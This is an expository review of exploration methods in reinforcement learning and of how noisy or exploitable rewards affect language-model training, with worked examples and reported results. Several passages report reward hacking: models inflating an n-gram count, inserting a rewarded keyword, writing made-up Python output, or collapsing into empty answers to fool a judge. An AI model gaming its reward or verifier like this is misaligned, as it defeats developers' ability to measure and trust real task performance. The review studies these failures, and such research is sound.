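Each sign records which side of a random plane the state falls on, so similar states usually get the same sign. If two states' lists point 10 degrees apart, each sign has about a 94% chance of matching. Their whole codes match about 40% of the time with 16 signs, but less than 3% with 64. A larger $k$ therefore makes the count distinguish states more finely. *CDE* (2025) applies the same kind of hashing to language models' answers.

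The method in *#Exploration* counts only states, not the actions taken in them. In the corridor, the bonus would still lead a fast learner back to the farthest position it had reached. The learner would then have to find the next step by trial, because neither direction would have its own bonus.

Another approach describes each state and action by a vector of features, $\phi$. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that when values depend linearly on features, theorists replace counts with confidence sets in feature space. These sets have the shape of ellipses, so the resulting bonus is called *elliptical*:

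$$b = \beta\sqrt{\phi^\top \Lambda^{-1} \phi}, \qquad \Lambda = \lambda I + \sum_i \phi_i \phi_i^\top$$

The sum runs over everything the agent has tried so far, and the small positive number $\lambda$ makes the matrix $\Lambda$ invertible. The bonus is large when $\phi$ points in a direction that earlier experience has hardly covered.

Counts are a special case. Give each combination of state and action a feature of its own, which is 1 for that combination and 0 for all others. Each try then adds 1 to a single entry on the diagonal of $\Lambda$, and after $N$ tries that entry is $N + \lambda$. Inverting a diagonal matrix inverts each entry, so the bonus becomes

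$$b = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N + \lambda}}$$

With $\lambda$ close to zero, this is the MBIE-EB bonus.

Shared features let the agent generalize, but they can also make the bonus too small for a new combination of them. Suppose one feature marks being in a vault and another marks holding a key. The agent has been in the vault without the key 99 times and has held the key elsewhere 99 times. With $\lambda = 1$, both diagonal entries are 100, and the bonus for entering the vault with the key is only $0.14\beta$, although the agent has never done it. A third feature for the combination would raise the bonus to about $1.01\beta$.

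A more recent method, which *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) credits to Lobel and colleagues (2023), estimates visit counts using random numbers. In a simple version, the program flips a coin whenever the agent visits a state, labels the visit +1 or −1, and trains a network to predict the label from the state. Because the labels are random, the network's best prediction is the average of the labels it has seen for that state. After one visit the average is +1 or −1, and after 100 it is typically about 0.1 away from zero. After $N$ visits, the square of the average has an expected value of exactly $1/N$, so averaging the squared predictions of several networks gives an estimate of $1/N$. The bonus is the square root of that estimate.

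### Montezuma's Revenge

The best-known test of pseudo-counts is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps. To leave the first room, the player must climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and go back to open a door. Most agents before 2016 scored close to zero on average.

Bellemare and colleagues added a pseudo-count bonus to DQN, an agent that uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action from the screen. The bonus was $0.05/\sqrt{N + 0.01}$, which is 0.5 for an entirely new screen and about 0.05 for one with a pseudo-count of 1. After 50 million frames, the agent had seen 15 of the game's rooms, compared with two for the same agent without the bonus. Its average score was 2,461 at that point and 3,439 after 100 million frames, and one run consistently scored 6,600. These were the highest scores anyone had reported for it.

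The learning algorithm also affected the results. The team had modified DQN to learn partly from the total reward of whole episodes, which carries a late reward or bonus back to earlier decisions more quickly. Without this change, the agent with the bonus still explored much more than the agent with no bonus, but its performance soon deteriorated. With a different algorithm, A3C, the same kind of bonus produced an average score of only 142.5 after 200 million frames. The score rose to 1,127 when losing a life no longer counted as the end of an episode.

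Ostrovski and colleagues then asked whether a better density model would improve exploration. DQN reached a higher maximum score with their neural model than with the older model in 52 of 57 Atari games. But the researchers also found that learning from whole episodes greatly helped exploration in the games with the rarest rewards, which makes it harder to tell how much of the progress came from the bonus.

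Researchers had been comparing bonuses using agents with different learning algorithms, training times and versions of the games. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) tried to separate the effect of the bonus from these other differences. They gave every bonus to the same agent, a stronger descendant of DQN called Rainbow, and trained it for 200 million frames each time.

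- On Montezuma's Revenge, ε-greedy choice did poorly, while the original pseudo-counts reached about 5,000 points. That matched the newer bonuses, including random network distillation, which rewards prediction errors.
- On five of the six hard exploration games, the bonuses did about as well as ε-greedy choice. On one of them, Gravitar, ε-greedy choice beat the other methods by a wide margin.
- On games where exploration is easy, pseudo-counts did worse than ε-greedy choice in every case except Seaquest. Two newer bonuses matched ε-greedy choice but did not beat it.

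The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the bonuses. The team tuned them only on Montezuma's Revenge, and their version of random network distillation lacked other techniques that had been critical to its original score. Some groups were also training agents about ten times as long by then. But the results on the easy games are what we would expect, because a bonus changes the agent's objective and helps little when random actions already find plenty of reward.

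Bellemare and colleagues had classified the other games as hard because ε-greedy agents explored them inefficiently, but the games may no longer have been hard in that sense. Ali Taïga and colleagues suspect that later progress came from better credit assignment. A high score on Montezuma's Revenge is therefore weak evidence that a bonus will help elsewhere.

### What counts as the same state

Every count depends on a decision about which states to treat as the same. In the corridor this is easy, because the agent sees its position. If its observations also included a clock showing the time since training began, no observation would ever recur, and a program that counted whole observations would treat them all as equally novel. At the other extreme, a program that distinguished only odd positions from even ones would soon treat position 19 as familiar because the agent had often been at position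 1.

In larger environments the designer makes this choice indirectly, through the density model, the length of the hash code or the features. Bellemare and colleagues shrank each Atari screen to 42 by 42 pixels in eight shades of grey before passing it to their model, so the agent could not earn a bonus for details lost in this step. They left open what determines which states the model treats as similar and how to fit that similarity to a task.

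Language models face an extreme form of the clock problem, because each state contains all the text so far and never repeats within an answer. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead counts short runs of recent tokens. It reports that directly rewarding the number of distinct runs led to reward hacking, in which the model raised the count without exploring usefully.

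Even a sensible grouping can lead the agent to explore the wrong thing. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe a machine with a display and an alarm that may ring once or never. At the start, the agent can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but permanently turns off the display, or skip the inspection and keep the display on. The display shows random digits and colours, but the agent already knows the rule that generates them, so it learns nothing by watching.

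This example counts how often the agent has seen each of four possible observations, and seeing one for the $k$th time earns a bonus of $1/\sqrt{k}$. The total bonus is larger when sightings are spread across observations. Seeing one observation 100 times earns 18.6 in total, while seeing each of the four 25 times earns 34.6. After an inspection, almost every observation is the same, while the display keeps producing different ones. Viteri and colleagues proved that if the agent collects the bonus over 64 steps or more, every policy that maximizes the total bonus skips the inspection.

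## Which other intrinsic rewards lead to exploration, and which mislead the agent?

Compared with counts, other intrinsic rewards more directly measure what the agent has yet to learn, usually through its predictions. Several would still lead the agent to skip the inspection and keep the alarm machine's display on.

### Prediction error and random network distillation

In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for its wrong predictions, as Bhaskara and Wang (2026) recount in *Curiosity-Critic*. The agent trains a model to predict the next observation from the current state and action. After each action, its intrinsic reward is the distance between the prediction and what it observes. It then trains the model on that observation, so the same step earns less reward next time. In the corridor, the model would soon learn where each choice the agent had tried leads, and only untried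 choices would still earn much reward.

With images, most of the pixels may have nothing to do with the agent. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (Pathak and colleagues, 2017) therefore predicts a list of features instead of the image. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, describe its three parts:

- An encoder turns each observation into features.
- An inverse model looks at the features before and after a step and guesses which action the agent took. Training the encoder for this task makes it keep what the agent's actions affect and discard the rest.
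- A forward model predicts the next features from the current ones and the action. Half of its squared error is the intrinsic reward.

Random network distillation (Burda and colleagues, 2018) does without predictions of the future. It uses two networks. The first, $f^*$, has random weights that never change, so it assigns each state an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers. The second, $\hat f$, learns to reproduce those numbers for the states the agent visits. The intrinsic reward is

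$$r = \lVert \hat f(s) - f^*(s) \rVert^2$$

The error is small for familiar states and large for unfamiliar ones, so this is a novelty bonus that needs no counts.

### The noisy-TV problem

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes two causes of prediction error: *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from having too little data, and *aleatoric* uncertainty, which is randomness in the environment itself. More data removes only the epistemic kind. An agent rewarded for both can get stuck in front of a television showing static, because it never learns to predict the next image.

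For example, suppose a room contains a picture that is always white, which we write as 1. The agent's model starts with a prediction of 0.5 and moves it halfway towards 1 after each look. The squared errors are 0.25, 0.0625, 0.0156 and so on. Their sum never exceeds 1/3, however long the agent stays.

Next door, a screen shows black (0) or white (1) at random on each look. The first look also earns the agent 0.25. After that, the model keeps shifting its prediction towards the latest image, and the average reward rises towards 0.33 per look. Over 100 looks, the agent earns about 33 from the screen, compared with 0.33 for learning everything about the room. A better model would not solve the problem, because even one that always predicted 0.5, the best possible guess, would earn the agent 0.25 per look.

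The newer methods protect the agent only partly. The inverse model filters out a television that is always on, since the agent's actions don't affect it, but not one the agent controls with a remote, because the picture then reveals which action the agent took. In random network distillation, the target contains no randomness, but every new image of static is an input the second network has never trained on, so static can still produce a reward.

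### Information gain and empowerment

To earn *information gain*, the agent keeps a probability for each way the world might be and updates these probabilities after each observation. If the probability of world $Q$ was $q(Q)$ before the observation and is $p(Q)$ after it, the reward in bits is

$$r = \sum_Q p(Q) \log_2 \frac{p(Q)}{q(Q)}$$

In the example, an agent that thinks the picture is equally likely to be black or white gains one bit of information from its first look and nothing from later looks. If the agent already knows the screen is random, it gains nothing from watching.

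*Empowerment* measures how much influence the agent's actions have over what it will observe. Suppose the agent chooses a sequence of $n$ actions in advance and sees only the final observation, $Y_n$. Its empowerment is the largest amount of information that this observation can carry about the actions:

$$C_n = \max\, I(A_1, \dots, A_n;\, Y_n)$$

The maximum is over all probability distributions for choosing the sequence. An agent whose actions have no effect has zero empowerment. In the corridor, the agent can choose between two distinguishable results at each step, so for $n = 1$ its empowerment is one bit at every position from 0 to 19. Empowerment therefore gives the agent no reason to go further.

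### What would a perfect maximizer do?

The results of experiments with these rewards depend on both what the reward encourages and how well the agent learned to maximize it. Viteri and colleagues isolate what each reward encourages by working out mathematically which policies maximize it. To judge whether these policies explore well, they need a definition of exploration that does not depend on any of the rewards.

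Their definition compares two policies, $\pi$ and $\rho$, by the evidence they collect. A program receives the history of actions and observations from $\pi$ and must imitate the histories that $\rho$ would have produced from the same starting point. It does not know which of the possible worlds the agent is in. Policy $\pi$ explores at least as well as $\rho$ if, for every length $n$,

$$\inf_t\, \delta(K_{\pi,t}, K_{\rho,n}) = 0$$

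Here $K_{\pi,t}$ is the distribution of $\pi$'s histories after $t$ steps in each possible world, and $\delta$ is the smallest worst-case error across worlds that any imitation program can achieve. The condition therefore requires arbitrarily accurate imitations in every world once $\pi$ has run long enough. If $\rho$ can't imitate $\pi$ in return, $\pi$ explores strictly better than $\rho$.

In the alarm machine, the agent hears the alarm whether or not it inspected at the start. An agent that inspected can imitate one that didn't by copying what it heard from the alarm and generating the display's output from the known rule. But an agent that didn't inspect can't imitate one that did. However long the alarm has been silent, it may still ring later or may never ring, so the agent must guess what the inspection would have shown, with an error of 1/2. If a policy inspects with probability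 $s$, the error is $(1-s)/2$, so every policy that sometimes skips the inspection explores strictly worse than one that always inspects.

| Intrinsic reward | Does an agent that maximizes it inspect? |
|---|---|
| Count bonus, over 64 steps or more | Never |
| Surprise, with discounting | Never |
| Empowerment, with discounting or as a long-run average | Never |
| Information gain, with discounting or over a fixed number of steps | Always |
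| Information gain, added up forever without discounting | Either choice is optimal |

Surprise here means $-\log_2$ of the probability the agent gave to what it observed. At the start, both choices produce one of four equally likely observations, so the agent earns two bits either way. After that, it earns another bit each time the live display changes, but nothing from a dark display. Empowerment also fails, because the agent's buttons affect the digit on the live display. Keeping the display on therefore preserves one bit of influence, even though using that influence teaches the agent nothing.

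The last row of the table depends on the agent's initial beliefs. Viteri and colleagues assign a probability of 1/2 to the alarm never ringing and spread the rest over possible delays, each half as likely as the one before. This leaves the agent two bits to learn. An agent that only listens eventually learns both, but inspection provides one immediately, and discounting makes that early bit worth more.

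An objection to the definition is that it requires accuracy in every possible world. After ten silent checks of the alarm, an agent with these beliefs puts the chance of a later ring at only 1 in 1,025. On average it has lost very little by skipping the inspection, and it is badly wrong only in worlds it considers very unlikely. The standards of accuracy in every world and accuracy on average agree when there are finitely many possible worlds and each has nonzero probability. Viteri and colleagues proved that, in that case, a policy that explores strictly better always has a higher total information gain.

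Rewards that look similar to information gain can fail even then. In another of their examples, the agent can learn four random bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never the fourth. Suppose its reward is the total absolute change in its probabilities for the 16 possible worlds. Learning all four bits at once earns 1.875, because the probabilities change only once. Learning three bits one at a time earns 1 for each, or 3 in total, so the agent prefers to learn less. Information gain would favor the first option, which provides four bits rather than three.

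Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that rises with every strict improvement in exploration, but no general algorithm can compute it. They tested simplified versions on 22 small sets of worlds. One version led to lower imitation errors than a reward for squared changes in belief on 18 sets, tied on two and did worse on two. This is weak evidence of a practical advantage, because they designed the presentation and controls after looking at the cases, and an earlier benchmark with a criterion fixed in advance produced no wins. They trained no agents, so their results show where a reward leads an agent that maximizes it perfectly. An imperfect learner might still inspect the machine by accident.

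### Rewarding improvement instead of error

Neural networks don't assign a probability to every possible world, so practical methods have to approximate information gain. One approach rewards *learning progress*, meaning improvement in the agent's predictions. Schmidhuber's second proposal from 1991 measures how much one training step reduces the error on an observation.

Noise can still earn the agent this reward, because a training step towards a random image also reduces the error on that image. In the example with the room and the screen, each step halves the gap and so removes three-quarters of the squared error. The agent still earns about 0.25 each time it looks at the screen, as much as it earns from the whole room.

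Hou and colleagues avoid this with learning-progress monitoring. A second network estimates the average error that the previous version of the model made in the same situation. The reward is this estimate minus the current model's error on a new observation, with both on a logarithmic scale. On a random screen, the old and new errors are equal on average, so the reward averages zero.

Bhaskara and Wang's method, Curiosity-Critic, subtracts a different quantity. A network called the critic estimates how much error will remain once training has finished, and the agent earns only the excess:

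$$r_t = e(s_t, a_t \mid \theta_t) - \phi(s_t, a_t)$$

The first term is the current model's error and the second is the critic's estimate. Bhaskara and Wang derive this from the total improvement over everything the agent has seen. Setting the critic's estimate to zero gives ordinary prediction error, and replacing it with the error after one training step gives Schmidhuber's second proposal. If the added networks' estimates were exact, the four rewards would work out as follows in the example, leaving out the logarithms:

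| Intrinsic reward | Room, in total | Screen, per look in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Improvement after one step on the same image | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Learning-progress monitoring | 0.25 | 0 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 0.33 | 0 |

Hou and colleagues tested their method, learning-progress monitoring, in a 3D maze with 2,176 reachable states, using ten runs and no extrinsic reward. Without noise, another method that rewards distance from earlier states was slightly ahead, reaching 1,276 states. Learning-progress monitoring reached the most states when one wall displayed random pixels (1,434) and when a random photograph replaced the agent's view whenever it stood still (1,340).

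Learning-progress monitoring can explore less than other methods when there is no noise. In MountainCar, a task with a car in a valley, it reached 76.5% of the state space, while the Intrinsic Curiosity Module reached 90.9%. Hou and colleagues then added an action that replaced the observation with random numbers. Coverage fell to 67.0% with learning-progress monitoring and to 12.8% with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. With a method that rewards disagreement among several models, it fell from 91.2% to 61.0%. The difference between 67.0% and 61.0% may be due to chance, because there were only five runs and their results varied widely.

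Bhaskara and Wang used a 30 by 30 grid. Each of the 450 cells in the left half shows a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the right half shows a new random pattern on every visit. The agent starts on the border and moves for 35,000 steps. Its model is then tested on how well it predicts the patterns in the left half. The table gives averages over five runs.

| What the agent maximizes | Final error on the fixed half |
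|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Random network distillation, applied to the pixels | 6.84 |
| Count bonus | 5.59 |
| Improvement after one step | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation, applied to the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| Curiosity-Critic with the true noise level supplied | 1.74 |

A model that predicted 0.5 for every pixel would have an error of 7.07, so the prediction-error agent had learned essentially nothing about the fixed half. The two results for random network distillation differ only in the networks' input. The noise has no effect when the input is just the position, but the designer must know which part of the observation to leave out.

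Curiosity-Critic spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps in the fixed half, compared with 43% for random movement. Random movement does well here because the grid has no walls, so the result may not hold in environments that are hard to cross. Bhaskara and Wang also left out methods that use several models.

### Disagreement between models

Disagreement among several models trained on the same data also approximates information gain. Their predictions differ where data are scarce. On a random screen, they all learn to predict the same average image, so the disagreement disappears even though the prediction errors remain. Plan2Explore rewards this disagreement at each step of a trajectory that the agent simulates with its own model of the environment.

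Joseph and colleagues point out that such a trajectory can collect the same reward repeatedly by returning to a single unknown spot. Their method, conditional information gain, subtracts what earlier steps of the trajectory would already have revealed. The reward for step $t$ is

$$r_t = \log(\text{disagreement}_t + \text{noise} - \text{overlap}_t)$$

Suppose the disagreement is 4 and the noise term is 1. The first step to such a state earns a reward of $\log 5 = 1.61$. If a second step would teach the agent exactly the same thing, the overlap is 3.2 and the step earns only $\log 1.8 = 0.59$. A second step that would teach it something unrelated still earns the full 1.61.

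The experiments compared seven methods on twelve tasks without extrinsic reward, with five runs per method on each task. Five of the tasks included noise that the agent could trigger. In three noisy grid worlds, only conditional information gain and Plan2Explore still reached the goal regularly. The other five, including the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and random network distillation, dropped to almost no successes. Conditional information gain and Plan2Explore use the same set of models, so disagreement among these models probably explains their resistance to noise, while the overlap term explains the remaining difference between them. In one noise-free grid world with seven rooms, conditional information gain succeeded about ten times as often as Plan2Explore.

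It had the best overall score but was not the best on every task. A method that rewards spread-out states had about twice as many successes in a noise-free maze with blocked doors. On a noisy button puzzle, a product of two older bonuses did best, and Joseph and colleagues can't explain why.

### Giving the agent a goal

An agent can also avoid the noise by pursuing a goal. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that is shown one goal state and given no other reward. The agent learns features for every state and moves towards states whose features resemble those of the goal. At first, nearly all states resemble the goal. Training on unsuccessful trajectories makes the visited states resemble it less, so the agent moves on to others. This is similar to the optimism of R-max.

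Researchers compared the goal-conditioned agent with one that combined random network distillation with PPO, a standard algorithm for training policies. In an 11 by 11 maze with four rooms, the bottom-left room added a random number to the agent's observations at every step. Counting each combination of place and random number as a separate cell gives 371 cells. After 300,000 steps, the agent with random network distillation had visited 91% of them and the goal-conditioned agent 36%. The lower figure is better because most of the extra cells are noise. The agent with random network distillation also spent two to four times as long in the noisy room as the goal-conditioned agent.

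The difference in task success was much smaller. Without noise, the goal-conditioned agent reached the goal in 98% of attempts and the other agent in 90%. The noise reduced these rates by about 8% and 11%. The two agents also used different learning algorithms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the novelty bonus. A goal-conditioned agent needs a goal it can reach. When Bastankhah and colleagues gave a simplified version of the agent an unreachable goal, it explored the whole maze and then wandered at random.

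### Losing the frontier

Even without noise, a novelty bonus can fail because it fades. Suppose an agent starts where two corridors meet, reaches position 12 in the first, then turns to the second and spends a long time there. Position 13 of the first corridor would still give a large bonus, but the 12 positions before it now give almost none. Training on the second corridor may also have overwritten the correct choices the agent's network had learned for the first. Ecoffet and colleagues, who introduced the Go-Explore algorithm in 2019, call this problem *detachment*. R-max avoids it by keeping a complete table and planning a route, which is rarely possible with images.

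A bonus that resets every episode does not fade in this way. But Joseph and colleagues note that it treats familiar and uncertain regions alike if both are new within the episode.

Go-Explore remembers the frontier explicitly:

1. The agent keeps an archive of the states it has reached, grouping similar ones together, with a route to each.
2. It picks a state from the archive, usually one that it has not picked often.
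3. It returns to that state without exploring on the way.
4. It explores from there, for example with random actions, and adds any new states to the archive. If it finds a better route to an old state, it replaces the stored one.

Separating the third step from the fourth matters because random actions can keep the agent from getting back to a distant position. An agent that knows the first 19 choices in the corridor but uses ε-greedy choice with ε = 0.1 makes all 19 correctly in only 38% of episodes. If it instead returned reliably to its farthest position and chose at random only from there, it would reach the end after about 21 episodes on average, compared with a million if it chose at random from the start.

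Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge without game-specific knowledge, compared with 3,439 for the pseudo-count agent. But during its search it could reset the game to any saved state. A robot can't reset its surroundings this way, so it would have to learn a policy for returning to earlier states. The original version also needed a second training phase to turn the routes it had found into a policy that could handle randomness.

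Like a visit count, the archive depends on how states are grouped. If each image on a screen of random static gets its own entry, these entries fill the archive and the agent keeps returning to the screen.

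## When several behaviours earn the same reward, which one does the agent learn?

A reward can only reinforce behaviour that the agent has tried, so when several behaviours earn the same reward, the agent tends to learn whichever one it tries early and often.

Suppose the corridor began with a fork at position 0, with left and right leading into separate passages, each with its own 19 correct choices and a reward of 1 at the end. An agent that gets through the left passage first will value left at 1 and right at 0. If it then always takes the action it values more, it will never reach the end of the right passage, which is just as good. Even R-max would give the agent no reason to keep searching, because no return can exceed 1.

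Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Rate or Fate?* that, on average, each GRPO update strengthens a successful kind of answer in proportion to how often the model writes it, so the most common kind is strengthened most and becomes even more common. For example, suppose half of a model's answers to a question fail, all in the same way, while 37.5% succeed by method A and 12.5% by method B. Both methods earn the same reward, but A starts out three times as common. Their equations imply that by the time failures have fallen to 1%, A accounts for about 94% of all answers and B for about 5%.

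These equations describe the average update. A real group contains only a few answers, and Rad and colleagues compare the resulting randomness to genetic drift in a small population. If A and B start out almost equally common, chance can determine which one the agent learns. This is one reason training runs that differ only in their *seed*, the number that determines their random choices, can end differently.

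### Accidental success

Early in training, the agent may favour a behaviour that the designer never wanted. Agarwal and colleagues, whose medal-table programs could return "USA" for the wrong reason, call this accidental success. In another example, a blind agent in a maze receives the instruction "Right Up Up Right" and earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the goal. It can also get there by going up, right, right and up. An agent that learns this route is not following the instruction, and will probably fail in a maze where the order of moves matters.

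Standard training maximizes the total probability of success, however that probability is divided among the successful programs. Agarwal and colleagues therefore began with an objective that gives equal weight to every successful program found so far. This led to the discovery of more successful programs, but didn't identify which of them were right. To do that, they added a second reward based on features such as a program's length and whether it mentions the same things as the question. They adjusted the feature weights to improve the trained agent's performance on questions held back from training. This favours the silver-medal program, which also works on other tables. The full method improved on earlier results by 1.2% and 2.4% on two benchmarks, but it can't remove a shortcut that also works on the held-back questions.

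*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes of AI systems surprising their developers, many involving loopholes in a reward. It includes only surprising cases, so it can't show how often they occur.

### When the verifier errs at random

A verifier produces a *false positive* when it accepts a wrong answer and a *false negative* when it rejects a correct one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. Both kinds are common. In one audit, four configurations of widely used mathematics verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Some language models used as judges approve a response containing only a colon.

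If errors strike at random, two numbers describe them: the false-positive rate (FPR), which is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate (FNR), the share of correct answers that it rejects. A correct answer then earns an average reward of $1 - \text{FNR}$, and a wrong one earns $\text{FPR}$. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so only the difference between the two matters:

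$$J = (1 - \text{FNR}) - \text{FPR} = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

A perfect verifier has $J = 1$. If $J$ is positive, correct answers earn more reward on average than wrong ones, so training makes them more common. At $J = 0$, the reward carries no information about correctness. If $J$ is negative, wrong answers earn more on average, so training makes those more common.

Rad and colleagues tested this by adding random errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table gives averages over five runs.

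| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | $J$ | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

In their theory, random errors with a positive $J$ slow learning but don't change its end point. The experiment stopped after 1,410 updates, while the noisy runs were still behind, so its results are consistent with this prediction but don't confirm it.

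Models can tolerate a surprising amount of random error in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which gives $J = 1 - 0.4 - 0.4 = 0.2$. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, still reached 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.85% without errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Qwen3 8B when the errors reversed the rewards of whole groups. The average reward late in training was 0.890 without errors, 0.870 with 30% of rewards reversed and 0.806 with 40%. At 50%, where $J$ is zero, it dropped to 0.355 and varied widely between seeds. The tolerance also depends on the model. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of rewards reversed, although $J$ was 0.4.

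A designer who knows both error rates can correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a correction that amounts to subtracting the false-positive rate from each reward and dividing the result by $J$. The corrected reward averages 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. The division also magnifies the noise, especially when $J$ is small. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested such corrections against errors that a model can learn to cause.

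### Errors the model can learn to cause

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied errors of that kind. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a verifier that accepted every correct answer and also any answer containing a chosen keyword. Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved about 21% of the problems before training. The results below come from separate training runs, each with its own verifier.

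| Verifier | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% |

With the "Certainly" verifier, the model learned to open with that word and then did the sum as before. Once nearly every answer earned a reward of 1, all the advantages were close to zero and learning stalled. With the "python" verifier, it learned to write a short program followed by a made-up output, since it couldn't run the code. For the sum above, it answered −33.054 instead of 79.637. Writing Python earned the reward every time, while working through the sum earned it only when the result was right, which at the start was about one time in five.

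$J$ could not have predicted the collapse. This verifier never rejects a correct answer, so $J$ equals one minus the false-positive rate and cannot be negative. The theory assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass, but here the model could write more of the wrong answers that passed.

Egashira and colleagues identified two properties of a keyword or phrase that help predict the outcome. One is how often the model writes it before training. The other is its *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that answers containing it would receive from a perfect verifier. This is positive if the phrase tends to appear in correct answers. They trained a separate model for each of dozens of three-word phrases, including these four:

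| Phrase that the verifier rewards | Share of answers containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

"Reason step by" and "let me verify" have almost the same conditional advantage, but the model wrote "reason step by" about twice as often at the start. When that phrase triggered the verifier's error, the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. When "let me verify" triggered it, the model learned to solve the problems and didn't exploit the error. In the most extreme case, an instruction-tuned model never wrote "python" during training, so the "python" verifier never made an error on its answers and the model learned much as it would have with a perfect verifier.

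The outcome can vary between runs because it depends on what the model happens to try. Egashira and colleagues repeated their main experiments with three seeds and saw the same kind of outcome each time. But Gupta and Joshi cite a study that used a language model to judge answers to mathematics problems, in which 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into submitting empty answers. Answers that exploited the judge's flaw may have been rare enough at first that luck determined which runs found them.

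A wrong answer key can also reward something the model already does. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes training a model with its own mistakes as the reference answers. Gupta and Joshi report an average loss across five benchmarks of 1.5 percentage points when 10% of the answers were wrong and 9.8 points when all were. Training on only wrong answers gave a lower pass@k than the untrained model's for k above 1, and worse results than rewarding correct formatting alone.

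Occasionally using a perfect verifier may not be enough to undo the damage. When Egashira and colleagues used one at every tenth step, it mostly fixed the stalled runs but only slowed the collapsing ones. Using it at every second step prevented collapse, but in most cases the models kept producing the rewarded keyword alongside correct reasoning.

### Why can random rewards improve a model?

If a coin flip determines each reward, $J$ is zero and the reward can't favour correct answers. Yet Shao and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models trained on random rewards improved little or got worse. Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations.

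GRPO usually clips updates, which limits how much each one can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, while one of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Shao and colleagues suggest that random updates therefore amplify what the model already tends to do. For Qwen2.5-Math, that includes reasoning in the style of code, which often accompanies its correct answers. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything useful. They found that clipping makes the model's choices less random, but that this alone doesn't make it more accurate.

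The model's training data may have included the test problems (contamination). When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it correctly supplied the rest for 54.60% of them, compared with 3.80% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards push the model towards retrieving stored answers instead of reasoning.

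Chen and colleagues argue that rewarding answers at random does less harm to a stronger model because fewer of its answers are wrong. They also report gains on Llama and QwQ models, which contamination of the Qwen-Math models can't explain. But model strength explains the lack of harm better than it explains the gains.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested whether the quality of the answers alone could explain the gains. They took two saved versions of the same OLMo-2 model. The earlier one had been trained on about 3.9 trillion tokens, and the later one on only 5 billion more, drawn from more carefully selected text. They then trained both versions on identical sets of answers with identical random rewards, 16 times for each combination, and tested them on newly generated arithmetic questions.

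| Answers written by | Version trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best of 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from the same answers and rewards, so the difference must come from the model being trained. The prompt also mattered. When Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, a still later version's accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. They conclude that the prompt brings out useful behaviour that the model can't yet use reliably, and that some random updates happen to reinforce it.

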